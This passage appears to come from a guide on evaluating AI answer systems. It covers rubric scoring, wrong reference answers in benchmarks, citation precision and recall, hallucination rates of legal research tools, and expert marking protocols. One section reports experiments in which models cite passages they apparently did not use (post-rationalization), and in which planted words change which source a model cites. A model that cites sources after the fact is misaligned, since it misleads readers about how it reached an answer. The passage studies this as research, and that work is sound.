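| HealthBench Professional | 525 | about 2 | clinicians' own queries |
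| LiveMedBench | 2,756 | about 6 | designed to avoid leaked questions |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 | about 4 | eleven languages; 39% of criteria are penalties |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 | 30 | no credit below 10 criteria |

Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional also has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has a threshold and gives no credit to an answer that covers too little. This may be right for a treatment plan, but it also means that nine met criteria count the same as none. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that experts have also written weighted rubrics for other professions.

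The weights assigned to rubric criteria are a weak point. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that the physicians behind HealthBench gave no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. The way experts group their requirements also changes the score. An answer earns full credit on a criterion such as "mentions at least one of the following" for a single item, but earns none on "mentions all of the following" if one item is missing. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria into equal parts and had the same model regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points. The ranking of six models did not change, so the effect matters mainly to people who read the absolute score. Splitting isn't always an improvement, since a physician who wrote "at least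 one of" may have intended one item to be enough.

Experts can avoid some of these problems when they write the rubric. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians put only one behaviour in each criterion and never scored the same medical claim twice. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a test of the finished rubric. A clinician picks the best and the worst of several AI-written notes on a patient's visit, then writes the criteria. The rubric passes only if the best note's lowest score in three markings is higher than the worst note's highest. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 1,646 passed. The test is fairly easy, because a rubric only has to separate the two extremes. The high number of failed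 drafts therefore suggests that experts often don't manage to write down their own judgment on the first attempt.

### One answer under three rules

We can now score the assistant's answer about the hiring software by hand. Suppose the expert has listed two vital nuggets: the deadline is 3 days, and section 19 shortens it because the fault harmed someone. The expert has also listed an okay nugget, that the deadline would otherwise be 15 days under section 12. The expert's rubric gives 5 points for stating the 3-day deadline, 3 for giving the harm as the reason and 2 for naming section 19, and subtracts 4 for any wrong deadline.

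| Rule | Calculation | Mark | Mark without the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the reference answer | 3 days = 3 days | 1 | 1 |
| Strict vital recall | 1 of 2 vital nuggets in full | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted rubric | (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The answer gives the harm but doesn't name section 19, so the second vital nugget has only partial support. Deleting the false sentence changes only the rubric score, and only because the expert thought to include a penalty for wrong deadlines. A marker who rejects any answer with a false statement would give 0. None of these marks is a mistake, but a test's scores have no clear meaning if markers use different rules.

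### Hard cases

Grading with a rubric can miss a false detail in an otherwise correct answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of AI-written answers from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, then had a model score both versions with the original rubric. The most common result in all three sets was no change in the score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered version in 60% of pairs on HealthBench, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On HealthBench Professional, the figure was close to 50%.

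Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the altered HealthBench answers thought about 80% of the errors could change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about some kinds of error, such as wrong doses, which the rubrics missed especially often. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every wrong number a model might add.

Checking each claim against search results caught the planted error in roughly three-quarters of 380 pairs with tied scores, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been right.

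A person marking a small question set can read every sentence of each answer. These clinicians applied a sensible rule, which was to mark an answer incorrect if it contained a false detail that could change what the reader does. The invented answer is incorrect under this rule because someone at the company might rely on the "30 days" the next time a fault harms nobody.

Strict vital recall gives no credit for a partly stated point, whereas the rubrics in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) give half a point. The choice matters more if markers differ in how often they judge a point partly supported. For the nuggets that assessors had edited, Pradeep and colleagues' assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases and partial support in 6.6%, while GPT-4o's figures were 27.2% and 18.7%. Under strict scoring, GPT-4o's total is 8.4 points lower than the assessors'.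 Half credit would close most of that gap, with totals of 36.6% for GPT-4o and 38.9% for the assessors. For a score like "40 out of 50", the expert has to say in advance which points an answer needs to count as correct, and can report completeness separately.

A refusal is correct if the archive has no answer. Otherwise it is a failure, but usually a less harmful one than a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues rank honest refusals above invented answers for this reason, but they count both as rejections when they reduce their scale to two levels, which loses important information. If all ten of A's failures were wrong answers but ten of B's fifteen were refusals, B gave only five wrong answers, and a cautious firm might prefer it. Reporting correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately preserves this difference.

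**A correct answer that the reference lacks.** Li and colleagues write nuggets as questions with a set of accepted answers. For the height of the Statue of Liberty, for example, they accept 305 feet or 93 metres. They also record whether a system must give all of the answers or just one. No list will contain every correct answer, so when an answer contradicts the reference or adds to it, an expert should check the documents before rejecting it. If the answer is right, the expert should extend the reference and re-mark every system's answer to that question. Otherwise the system whose answers the expert checked more closely has an advantage.

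Experts sometimes disagree about the correct answer. Suppose the invented statute didn't define harm, and one lawyer thought that losing a chance at a job counts while another did not. Scoring against either view would reward a system for sharing it. The best answer would explain the dispute, and the reference should state this. Finding out whether one view is an outlier takes more than two experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that 94.1% of the cases in HealthBench's physician agreement data have exactly two graders, so a disagreement leaves no majority. Questions that experts can't settle are better left out of the main score and reported separately.

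### Errors in the reference answers

Experts also write wrong reference answers. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model and an audit of its tests, cites an estimate that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong. It also cites a finding that wrong reference answers limit the achievable score on a large Arabic exam set to about 96%. Small sets have errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found wrong reference answers for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions (8%) in a high-school statistics exam, and none in two other exams.

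Humanity's Last Exam has the worst error rates. The research company FutureHouse found that published literature contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, later did its own check and put the rate at 18%. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

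Phan and colleagues probably made this worse by rejecting every question that leading models could already answer. A hard question passes this filter, but so does an easy one with a wrong answer key, because the models' correct answers don't match the key. Anyone who builds a small set from questions that current systems fail runs the same risk.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer, since the fault could also lie in the question or the explanation, and the uncertain group includes cases the reviewers could not resolve. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question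 or answer had been wrong.

Most audits save time by checking only suspicious questions. *Beyond Accuracy* checked those that at most one model got right. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), experts on classical Islamic scholarship reviewed 462 questions that a trial run had flagged and corrected 112 of them, changing the reference answer in 78. Such audits miss wrong reference answers that the models also give. A blind audit avoids this problem. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict what a fictional character would do, three experts answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert upheld the key every time but could see it, so this agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

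At an error rate of 3.3%, a set of 50 questions has an 81% chance of containing at least one wrong reference answer. At 4%, it has two on average. With two wrong references, A's true number of correct answers could be from 38 to 42, or 76% to 84%. Wrong references usually make good systems look worse, because these systems lose points for right answers that weaker systems would not have found. In the least favourable case for A, it matched both wrong references and B answered those questions correctly. Correcting the references would then reduce A's lead from five questions to one, and a third error of this kind would put B ahead. At the 18% error rate that Scale AI found, nine of the 50 references would be wrong, almost as many as A's ten failures.

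In a set this small, a second expert can check everything. Zhao and colleagues' annotators needed 15 to 23 minutes for each reference answer, so answering all 50 questions blind would take 12 to 20 hours. If there is time for only part of the set, the expert should check the questions that both systems failed and a random sample of the rest. Developers who check only their own system's failures will find only the errors that lowered its score.

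## What it means for an answer to be grounded in its sources

Researchers use the word "grounded" in three different senses. In the first, an answer follows from the retrieved passages, regardless of which ones it cites. In the second, the source cited beside a claim supports that claim. In the third, called citation faithfulness, the model used the cited source when it wrote the claim.

An answer can follow from the retrieved passages but cite the wrong one, or it can cite a source that supports it but that the model never used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the second case post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training, then look for a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. A reader can't tell this answer from one that the model took from the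 document.

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use overlapping names for different measures. Some use "answer faithfulness" for how well the cited documents support a statement, regardless of what the model used to produce it. Butler and Butler's score of 96% for one system measured support from the retrieved passages, so it can't be used to judge the system's citations.

### The "according to" test

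*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines support with a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

One example source is a paragraph about George Harrison that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release month of his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", November 1968. The statement being checked is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the statement counts as grounded.

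A statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can test it. "He was 25 years old" lacks a name and a date, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks the date. The marker therefore first uses the context to fill in the missing details. In the invented example, "It has 3 days" becomes "A company has 3 days to report a fault in its hiring software that caused it to reject qualified applicants." Section 19 supports this if the listener accepts that losing out on a job in this way is a harm.

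A statement can pass the test and still be false, because it can be attributable to a source that is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate question.

### Counting supported claims and citations

Suppose the invented assistant retrieves sections 12 and 19 and writes an answer with four claims. A marker applies the "according to" test to each claim twice, first with both passages and then with only the passage that the claim cites.

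| Claim | Cited passage | Do the retrieved passages support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has 3 days to report the fault | section 19 | yes | yes |
| The deadline is shorter because the fault harmed someone | section 12 | yes | no |
| Without harm, the company would have 15 days | section 12 | yes | yes |
| A late report leads to a fine | none | no | no citation |

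Three measures summarise such a table:

share of supported claims = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims = 3/4 = 0.75

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 2/3 = 0.67

citation recall = claims with a citation that supports them / all claims = 2/4 = 0.5

Precision falls when a model attaches bad citations, and recall also falls when it leaves citations out. If the assistant deleted the sentence about the fine, the share of supported claims would rise to 1 and recall to 0.67, while precision would stay the same.

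Some claims need several sources together to support them. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of the three "Lord of the Rings" films, which run 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. If each running time came from a different passage, no single citation would support the total. A marker should then judge the claim's citations together and count each one that supplies a necessary part as good.

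None of these measures detects a wrong answer with a good citation. The assistant's first answer to the hiring question, which gave 15 days and cited section 12, scores 1 on all three.

The share of supported claims can also look reassuring when many answers contain an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split the answers of eight research systems into claims and checked each claim against the evidence. One system combined keyword search with GPT-5. On questions about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence. But its answers contained 17.9 claims on average, and 20.1% of them had at least one such claim. This is close to what chance would produce. If each claim failed independently with a probability of 1.5%, the share of answers with at least one failure would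 be

1 − 0.985^17.9 = 24%.

An answer with three claims would have a 4% chance of containing an error. Results for whole answers therefore depend on the answers' length, while results for individual claims don't show how often a user will encounter an error. Das and colleagues report both.

### A scheme that combines correctness and grounding

Magesh and colleagues needed to grade whole answers because they wanted to check advertising claims. In 2023 and 2024, sellers of legal research tools had promised to avoid hallucinations, but they used the word in different senses. One executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any plausible but false response. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true if it meant only that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool would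 count as hallucination-free even if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* on every query.

Their own scheme first marks an answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. It then marks each correct answer as grounded if valid sources support its key claims, misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support the claim, or ungrounded if a key claim has no citation. These marks combine into three results. The last column applies the scheme to the invented system A, which answered 40 of its 50 questions correctly.

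| Correctness | Grounding | Result | Answers from system A |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | grounded | accurate | 32 |
| correct | ungrounded | incomplete | 3 |
| correct | misgrounded | hallucinated | 5 |
| incorrect | not marked | hallucinated | 8 |
| refusal | not marked | incomplete | 2 |

80% of A's answers are correct, but only 32/50 = 64% are accurate. Another (3 + 2)/50 = 10% are incomplete, and (5 + 8)/50 = 26% are hallucinated. The hallucination rate is higher than the 20% rate of incorrect answers because it includes five answers with the right conclusion but a bad citation. It would be 16% if "hallucination" meant only false statements, and 0 if it meant only invented sources, provided A's five bad citations all led to real sections.

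Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, any false statement makes an answer incorrect, even if the statement doesn't matter to the question, but an answer that leaves something out can still be correct. To be grounded, an answer needs sources only for its relevant, non-trivial claims, and a source that itself cites the right authority is enough. One bad citation makes the whole answer misgrounded, even if other claims have no citation.

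Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a legal sense. If a search program retrieves a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it accurately, many computer scientists would call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded, because that case doesn't govern the question. Their scores therefore measure the search and the writing together, which is useful to a buyer, who needs both to work. A developer who wants to know which of the two to fix also needs the share of claims that the retrieved documents support.

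### What the legal tools scored in 2024

Lexis+ AI did best on Magesh and colleagues' 202 questions, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave 42% accurate, 25% incomplete and 33% hallucinated answers. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave about 20% accurate and 62% incomplete answers, and it hallucinated on just over one question in six. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents.

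Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had nearly the same hallucination rate but were very different to use. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and was often unable to answer. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

Length may explain part of Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and under the scheme a single false statement is enough to count an answer as hallucinated. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval in 20%, compared with 28% and 47% for Lexis+ AI. One Westlaw answer included the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second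 Life*, but in the cited passage the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. Anyone could catch this error by comparing the claim with the passage.

The rates of 17% to 33% showed that the advertising of the time was false, but they predate the current products and can't be used to judge them. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that Lexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw its CoCounsel in August 2025.

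### Later tests of legal tools

A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions from American law firms to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers separately for accuracy and for citations, without knowing which product had written each one.

The specialised tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The gap was wider for citations, where the specialised tools scored 6 points higher on average. ChatGPT's citations were better only on questions that required the most recent information. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four products on both measures. Vals AI suggests this was partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out points in the reference answers.

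The 80% isn't comparable with Lexis+ AI's 65%, so the two figures can't show whether legal tools have improved. Vals AI reports shares of points, and an answer with minor legal errors still earns two of the three points for accuracy. Under Magesh and colleagues' scheme, the same answer would be incorrect. Hallucination rates can't be compared either, because Vals AI doesn't publish one.

The products also differ. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, all the market leaders are missing from the report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. Its results are good evidence that a general chatbot with web search can match some specialised tools on accuracy, but they can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

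Das and colleagues' August 2026 study measured unsupported claims in systems that they had assembled from standard parts. Besides an existing test set, they used 142 questions written by a legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system, 4% to 42% of the answers to the GDPR questions contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, as did 9% to 41% of the answers to the civil code questions. False-premise questions produced some of the highest rates, up to 55%, whereas the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had been most accurate on such questions.

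The figures from Das and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the ranking of the systems holds on the new questions. Keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the existing civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate on the expert's civil code questions was 33.8%, tied for second worst of the six systems. The rates for the systems with GPT-4 stayed low. Das and colleagues leave expert review of the labels to future work, so some of these differences may come from labeling errors.

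### Testing whether the model used its source

The measures so far all compare texts with each other. Citation faithfulness concerns what happened inside the model, so measuring it requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then run a second search for sources. Their citations can't be faithful, because those sources can't have influenced the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw also added citations in a second pass, because it repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They guessed that this pass left out cases that carried a warning flag.

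Wallat and colleagues devised a test for systems that write an answer and its citations together. They have a model answer a question with citations, copy a few words of the answer into a document the model hadn't cited for them, and ask the question again with the original source still in the prompt. A model that chooses citations based on what documents mean should cite the same source as before. If it now cites the altered document, it probably chose that citation by matching words.

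They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The planted text was usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited it in 12% of cases when it was planted in random documents, 57% when it was in documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was in documents the model had cited for something else. These percentages count only the answers in which the original statement reappeared, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. As a share of all answers, the 57% would be roughly 36% to 40%.

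Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence in the model's answers, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters. When asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

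The control is the same prompt without the planted words, and it is needed because a model might have cited the passage anyway. In the main test, the control rate is zero because Khan and Bhuyan planted words only in passages that the model had not cited. In another variant, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When they counted any citation of such a passage, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

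The next table gives the share of citations that moved to the planted words, after subtracting the control.

| Question set | Planted in an ignored passage | Planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The two experiments used different models, citation formats and rules for choosing and counting the planted words, so the gap between 57% and these rates doesn't mean that models have improved. The missing control probably doesn't explain the gap, because Command R+ hadn't cited the documents behind the 57% before the words were planted either. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so neither experiment's results should be applied to a system in use today.

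Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers to search questions. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. An improvement of about 7 points would probably have shown up. This fits their training, in which the reward did not depend on citing the right passage.

### Do planted words count as support?

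Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise an objection to the probe. After the planting, the passage does contain words from the claim, so a model instructed to answer from the passages might be following that instruction when it cites this one.

Under the "according to" test, the objection fails for the doctored plot summary but can hold for short claims. The summary ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which names neither a role nor a film. Nobody would agree that, according to this passage, Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", so the citation is bad even with the planted words. But if the invented assistant wrote "The deadline is 3 days", Khan and Bhuyan's rule would copy "deadline is 3 days" into another passage. That passage would then contain nearly the whole claim, and citing it would be defensible.

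The second column of percentages in the table covers passages from unrelated questions, which have no context that could combine with the planted words to support the claim. The rates were lower for these passages, but about half to three-quarters of the effect remained. Partial support from the surrounding text therefore can't explain most of it, though the planted words could still amount to a full claim on their own. Khan and Bhuyan write that checking a sample of cases by hand would settle how often this happens, but they haven't done so.

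The citation format also matters. Khan and Bhuyan's model could give only one citation per sentence, so to cite the planted words it had to drop a source that fully supported the sentence. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so some of the 57% may be cases where it kept the original source and added the doctored one, which is a smaller fault.

Even without this objection, the probe doesn't measure the share of unfaithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. But a model may have read the right passage in the first run and been distracted by the planted words in the second. Or it may answer from memory and cite the same matching passage both times. The experiments do show that a few copied words can change which passage a model cites, which is reason enough not to treat citations as a record of how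 the model reached its answer.

A user who opens section 19 and finds the 3 days there can rely on the answer, however the model got there. The developers of the invented assistant have more reason to care how it got there, because a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old deadline after the law changes. Wallat and colleagues' definition suggests a direct check, which they didn't run. The developers could change 3 days to 5 in a copy of section 19 and ask again. If the assistant still answers "3 days" and cites section 19, it isn't using the section.

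### Hard cases

Suppose system A correctly answers "3 days" but cites section 12, which is irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues would count this as a hallucination, just like a wrong deadline, but the two errors affect users differently. A user who trusts the answer without checking will meet the deadline, while one who opens section 12 will find 15 days and may reject a correct answer. A single hallucination rate doesn't distinguish the two errors, so an expert should record correctness and grounding separately and combine them only afterwards. A reader can then see that 5 of A's 13 hallucinated answers had the right conclusion.

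**A false claim taken faithfully from an outdated source.** Suppose the legislature has shortened the 3 days in section 19 to 2, but the archive still has the old text. The assistant retrieves, uses and cites that text and answers "3 days". The answer passes every test of grounding but is wrong. Magesh and colleagues mark such an answer as incorrect and don't mark its grounding, so their marks don't show that the archive is at fault and not the model. The marker should note this, since no change to the model would help.

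Sometimes the cited source itself contradicts the answer. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. The archive was up to date, but the tool misinterpreted the case. A marker who checked only whether the case mentioned the law would have accepted the citation.

Markers also disagree about how bad an outdated citation is when the answer is right. Magesh and colleagues count a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, but concede that such a case can help a lawyer start researching. Vals AI awards two of the three points for citations to law that has since changed.

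Checking claims one at a time can miss an error in how an answer weighs conflicting sources. Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled what employees must prove when they claim their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. It cited one case for one standard and two for another. Even if it described all three accurately, its conclusion was wrong, because the first case was the most recent controlling decision and the other two came from lower courts. A marker has to know which source prevails to notice this error, so the reference answer should state it.

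If sources conflict and none prevails, the answer should attribute each position to its source. Suppose two equally authoritative texts give companies 3 and 5 days. "Companies have 3 days" fails as a summary of both, while "One text gives 3 days and the other gives 5" passes the "according to" test for each. Another country's law that gives 30 days doesn't create such a conflict, because it doesn't apply to the company.

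A grounded answer can include common knowledge without a citation. Section 19 does not mention hiring software or rejected applicants. The claim that the fault harmed those applicants comes from the question and from an ordinary understanding of harm, and a marker who demanded a source for it would reject nearly every good answer. Magesh and colleagues exempt trivial claims, which covers some such cases, but people will disagree about which claims are trivial. Rashkin and colleagues make the same point about the film trilogy, since someone has to know which three films belong to it.

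The opposite problem is a model that cites sources for obvious details. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Gabby, a character in the novel "The Choice", is in a coma for three months. It attaches two citations to "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months", which is what the user asked for. If all five citations led to documents about the novel, citation precision would still be a perfect 1.

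An expert can prevent both problems by listing the claims that need a source for each question and computing citation recall over only those claims. In a small set, this can change the results considerably. If A's three ungrounded answers lacked citations only for common knowledge, its share of accurate answers would rise from 64% to 70%, and its share of incomplete answers would fall from 10% to 4%.

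## How experts mark answers

A marking protocol is a written plan for who marks the answers, what they see, what they record and what happens when they disagree. The invented archive needs one for 100 answers, two to each of the 50 questions. Most of the choices in a protocol trade experts' time against the reliability of the marks, and researchers have tested only some of these choices.

### Choosing the markers

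*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses raters such as tenured scholars who study the subject or journalists who have covered it for decades. Most of them had no part in writing the marking standards. Few projects can afford such raters. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork at $25 an hour. The physicians had 3 to 15 years of experience with patients, but the team concedes that some credentials could be outdated or false. The team also screened candidates in two pilot studies, asking them to explain any large disagreement with the others.

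A project can save money by giving each task to people with just enough training for it. Kim and colleagues had nine residents and fellows judge whether medical answers were true and complete, while nine medical students and graduates checked passages and references. This division makes sense because comparing a passage with a given statement mostly takes careful reading. The residents and fellows were less well matched to the questions. Four of the nine were in ophthalmology and three in emergency medicine, but the questions ranged from skin conditions to mental health. A marker working outside their specialty probably relies more on the reference answer and is less likely to notice its mistakes.

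The person who wrote a question may not be the best person to mark answers to it, even though they know the question best. *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018) reports bias when the same person wrote and answered a question, and the project then gave the two jobs to different people. For the same reason, someone who did not write a question's reference answer should mark at least some of the answers to that question.

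### Guidelines and a pilot round

Definitions leave many cases unresolved. One question in *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* was whether a patient used a CPAP machine, a breathing aid for sleep. When the record didn't mention a machine, one annotator took this to mean "no" and another marked the question as unanswerable. Both readings are reasonable, so only a written rule could make the annotators consistent.

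Worked examples help most near the boundary between two marks. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a passage advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week. This advice does not support the statement that diabetics should avoid sweets. In another, a passage lists nausea among a drug's side effects but not diarrhoea or constipation, so it partly supports a statement that names all three. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common weaknesses before any expert sees them, because the experts' time is the scarcest resource.

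In a pilot round, the experts independently mark a few answers, compare their marks and revise the guidelines. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) repeats this until disagreement is acceptably low, and doesn't treat the pilot marks as usable data. The medical records project needed five pilots. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), agreement on detailed labels rose from 0.53 in the pilot to 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement) after the team refined the guidelines. The 0.70 comes from different documents and from annotators with more practice, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole increase.

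Experts who have discussed the pilot answers will agree on them afterwards, which is a good reason to exclude those answers when reporting agreement, as *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) does. The experts may also have reached an understanding that is missing from the written guidelines. *ShiJianBench* (2026) tested for this by giving the finished guidelines to two people who hadn't helped develop them. These two agreed with each other at least as closely as the original pair had.

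A pilot for the invented archive might use ten extra questions. At the pace of *ExpertQA*, marking the 20 answers would take each expert 4.6 hours, and somebody would first have to write ten more reference answers. Using ten of the existing 50 questions would avoid the extra writing, but it would leave only 40 that the experts hadn't discussed.

### Hiding the system and mixing the order

An expert who knows which system is the older version may expect worse answers from it. Removing the systems' names takes almost no effort, but style can still reveal which system wrote an answer. *InspectorRAGet* (Fadnis, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which answers from a Llama model often opened with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the markers disliked. Developers can delete such openings and give all citations the same format before marking. This is sensible when the marks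 are for correctness, but not when they are for how much users like an answer.

Markers also get tired, and their standards can drift. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions within each batch and put them in different batches for different physicians, so that the same questions didn't always come last. They kept all the answers to a question in the same batch so that the physicians didn't have to switch back and forth.

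Keeping the answers to a question together has a second benefit if the same person marks them all, as in Kim and colleagues' study. A strict marker then lowers every system's score on that question. If one expert marked all of system A's answers and another marked all of system B's, a difference in strictness would look like a difference between the systems. But a mediocre answer may seem better right after a bad one. Fadnis and colleagues showed the answers in random order, which spreads this effect evenly over the systems but doesn't remove it.

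None of these three studies measured how much the marks would have changed without such precautions. But the precautions require so little effort that a small project should take them anyway.

### Whole answers, sentences or citations

In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) split answers into claims because one mark for a whole answer can hide a dangerous error. They also warn against checking claims only against the retrieved text. A poorly chosen passage may support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a serious illness, in these children. A marker would need medical knowledge or another source to catch this error.

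Bologna and colleagues tested whether experts agree more when they rate single sentences rather than whole answers. They took 100 questions from patients, each with one answer by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by the largest Llama 3.1 model. Three physicians rated every answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They alternated between rating whole answers and rating up to six sentences from an answer one at a time. The sentence column gives two agreement figures where the study scored the sentences in two ways. A figure of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

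| | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| Time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

A physician can usually tell whether a single sentence is true, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer, and a missing warning can't be marked on any one sentence. Agreement on correctness may also have been higher partly because nearly all the sentences were correct, which left little to disagree about. *LongEval* (2023) had already found that people agreed more when they checked summaries against their source in smaller units.

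Which answers scored best also depended on whether markers rated whole answers or single sentences. When they rated whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When they rated single sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that markers rated the models' whole answers as more correct because they were longer. The sentence scores are more plausible, since a team of doctors had curated the physicians' answers.

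To reduce the experts' work, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer, which gave nearly the same results as rating six. Three sentences are enough to estimate a system's average, but not to decide whether one answer is correct. If one of eight sentences is false, three sentences drawn at random include it only 3/8 of the time. The experts on the invented archive should read every sentence, because a single wrong deadline makes an answer incorrect.

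Checking claims against their sources takes longest. In the 2024 TREC competition, systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that there was no money to check them all. The assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, which let them cover more topics. Under this rule, a sentence that cites section 12 and then section 19 for the 3-day deadline would get no credit for the second, correct citation.

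### Two levels or more

Experts differ in how they use the levels of a scale, so adding levels doesn't necessarily record more useful information. Bologna and colleagues collected ratings on five levels, then merged them into three because the finer distinctions had added variation and nothing useful. The five-point marks at Visa had the same problem.

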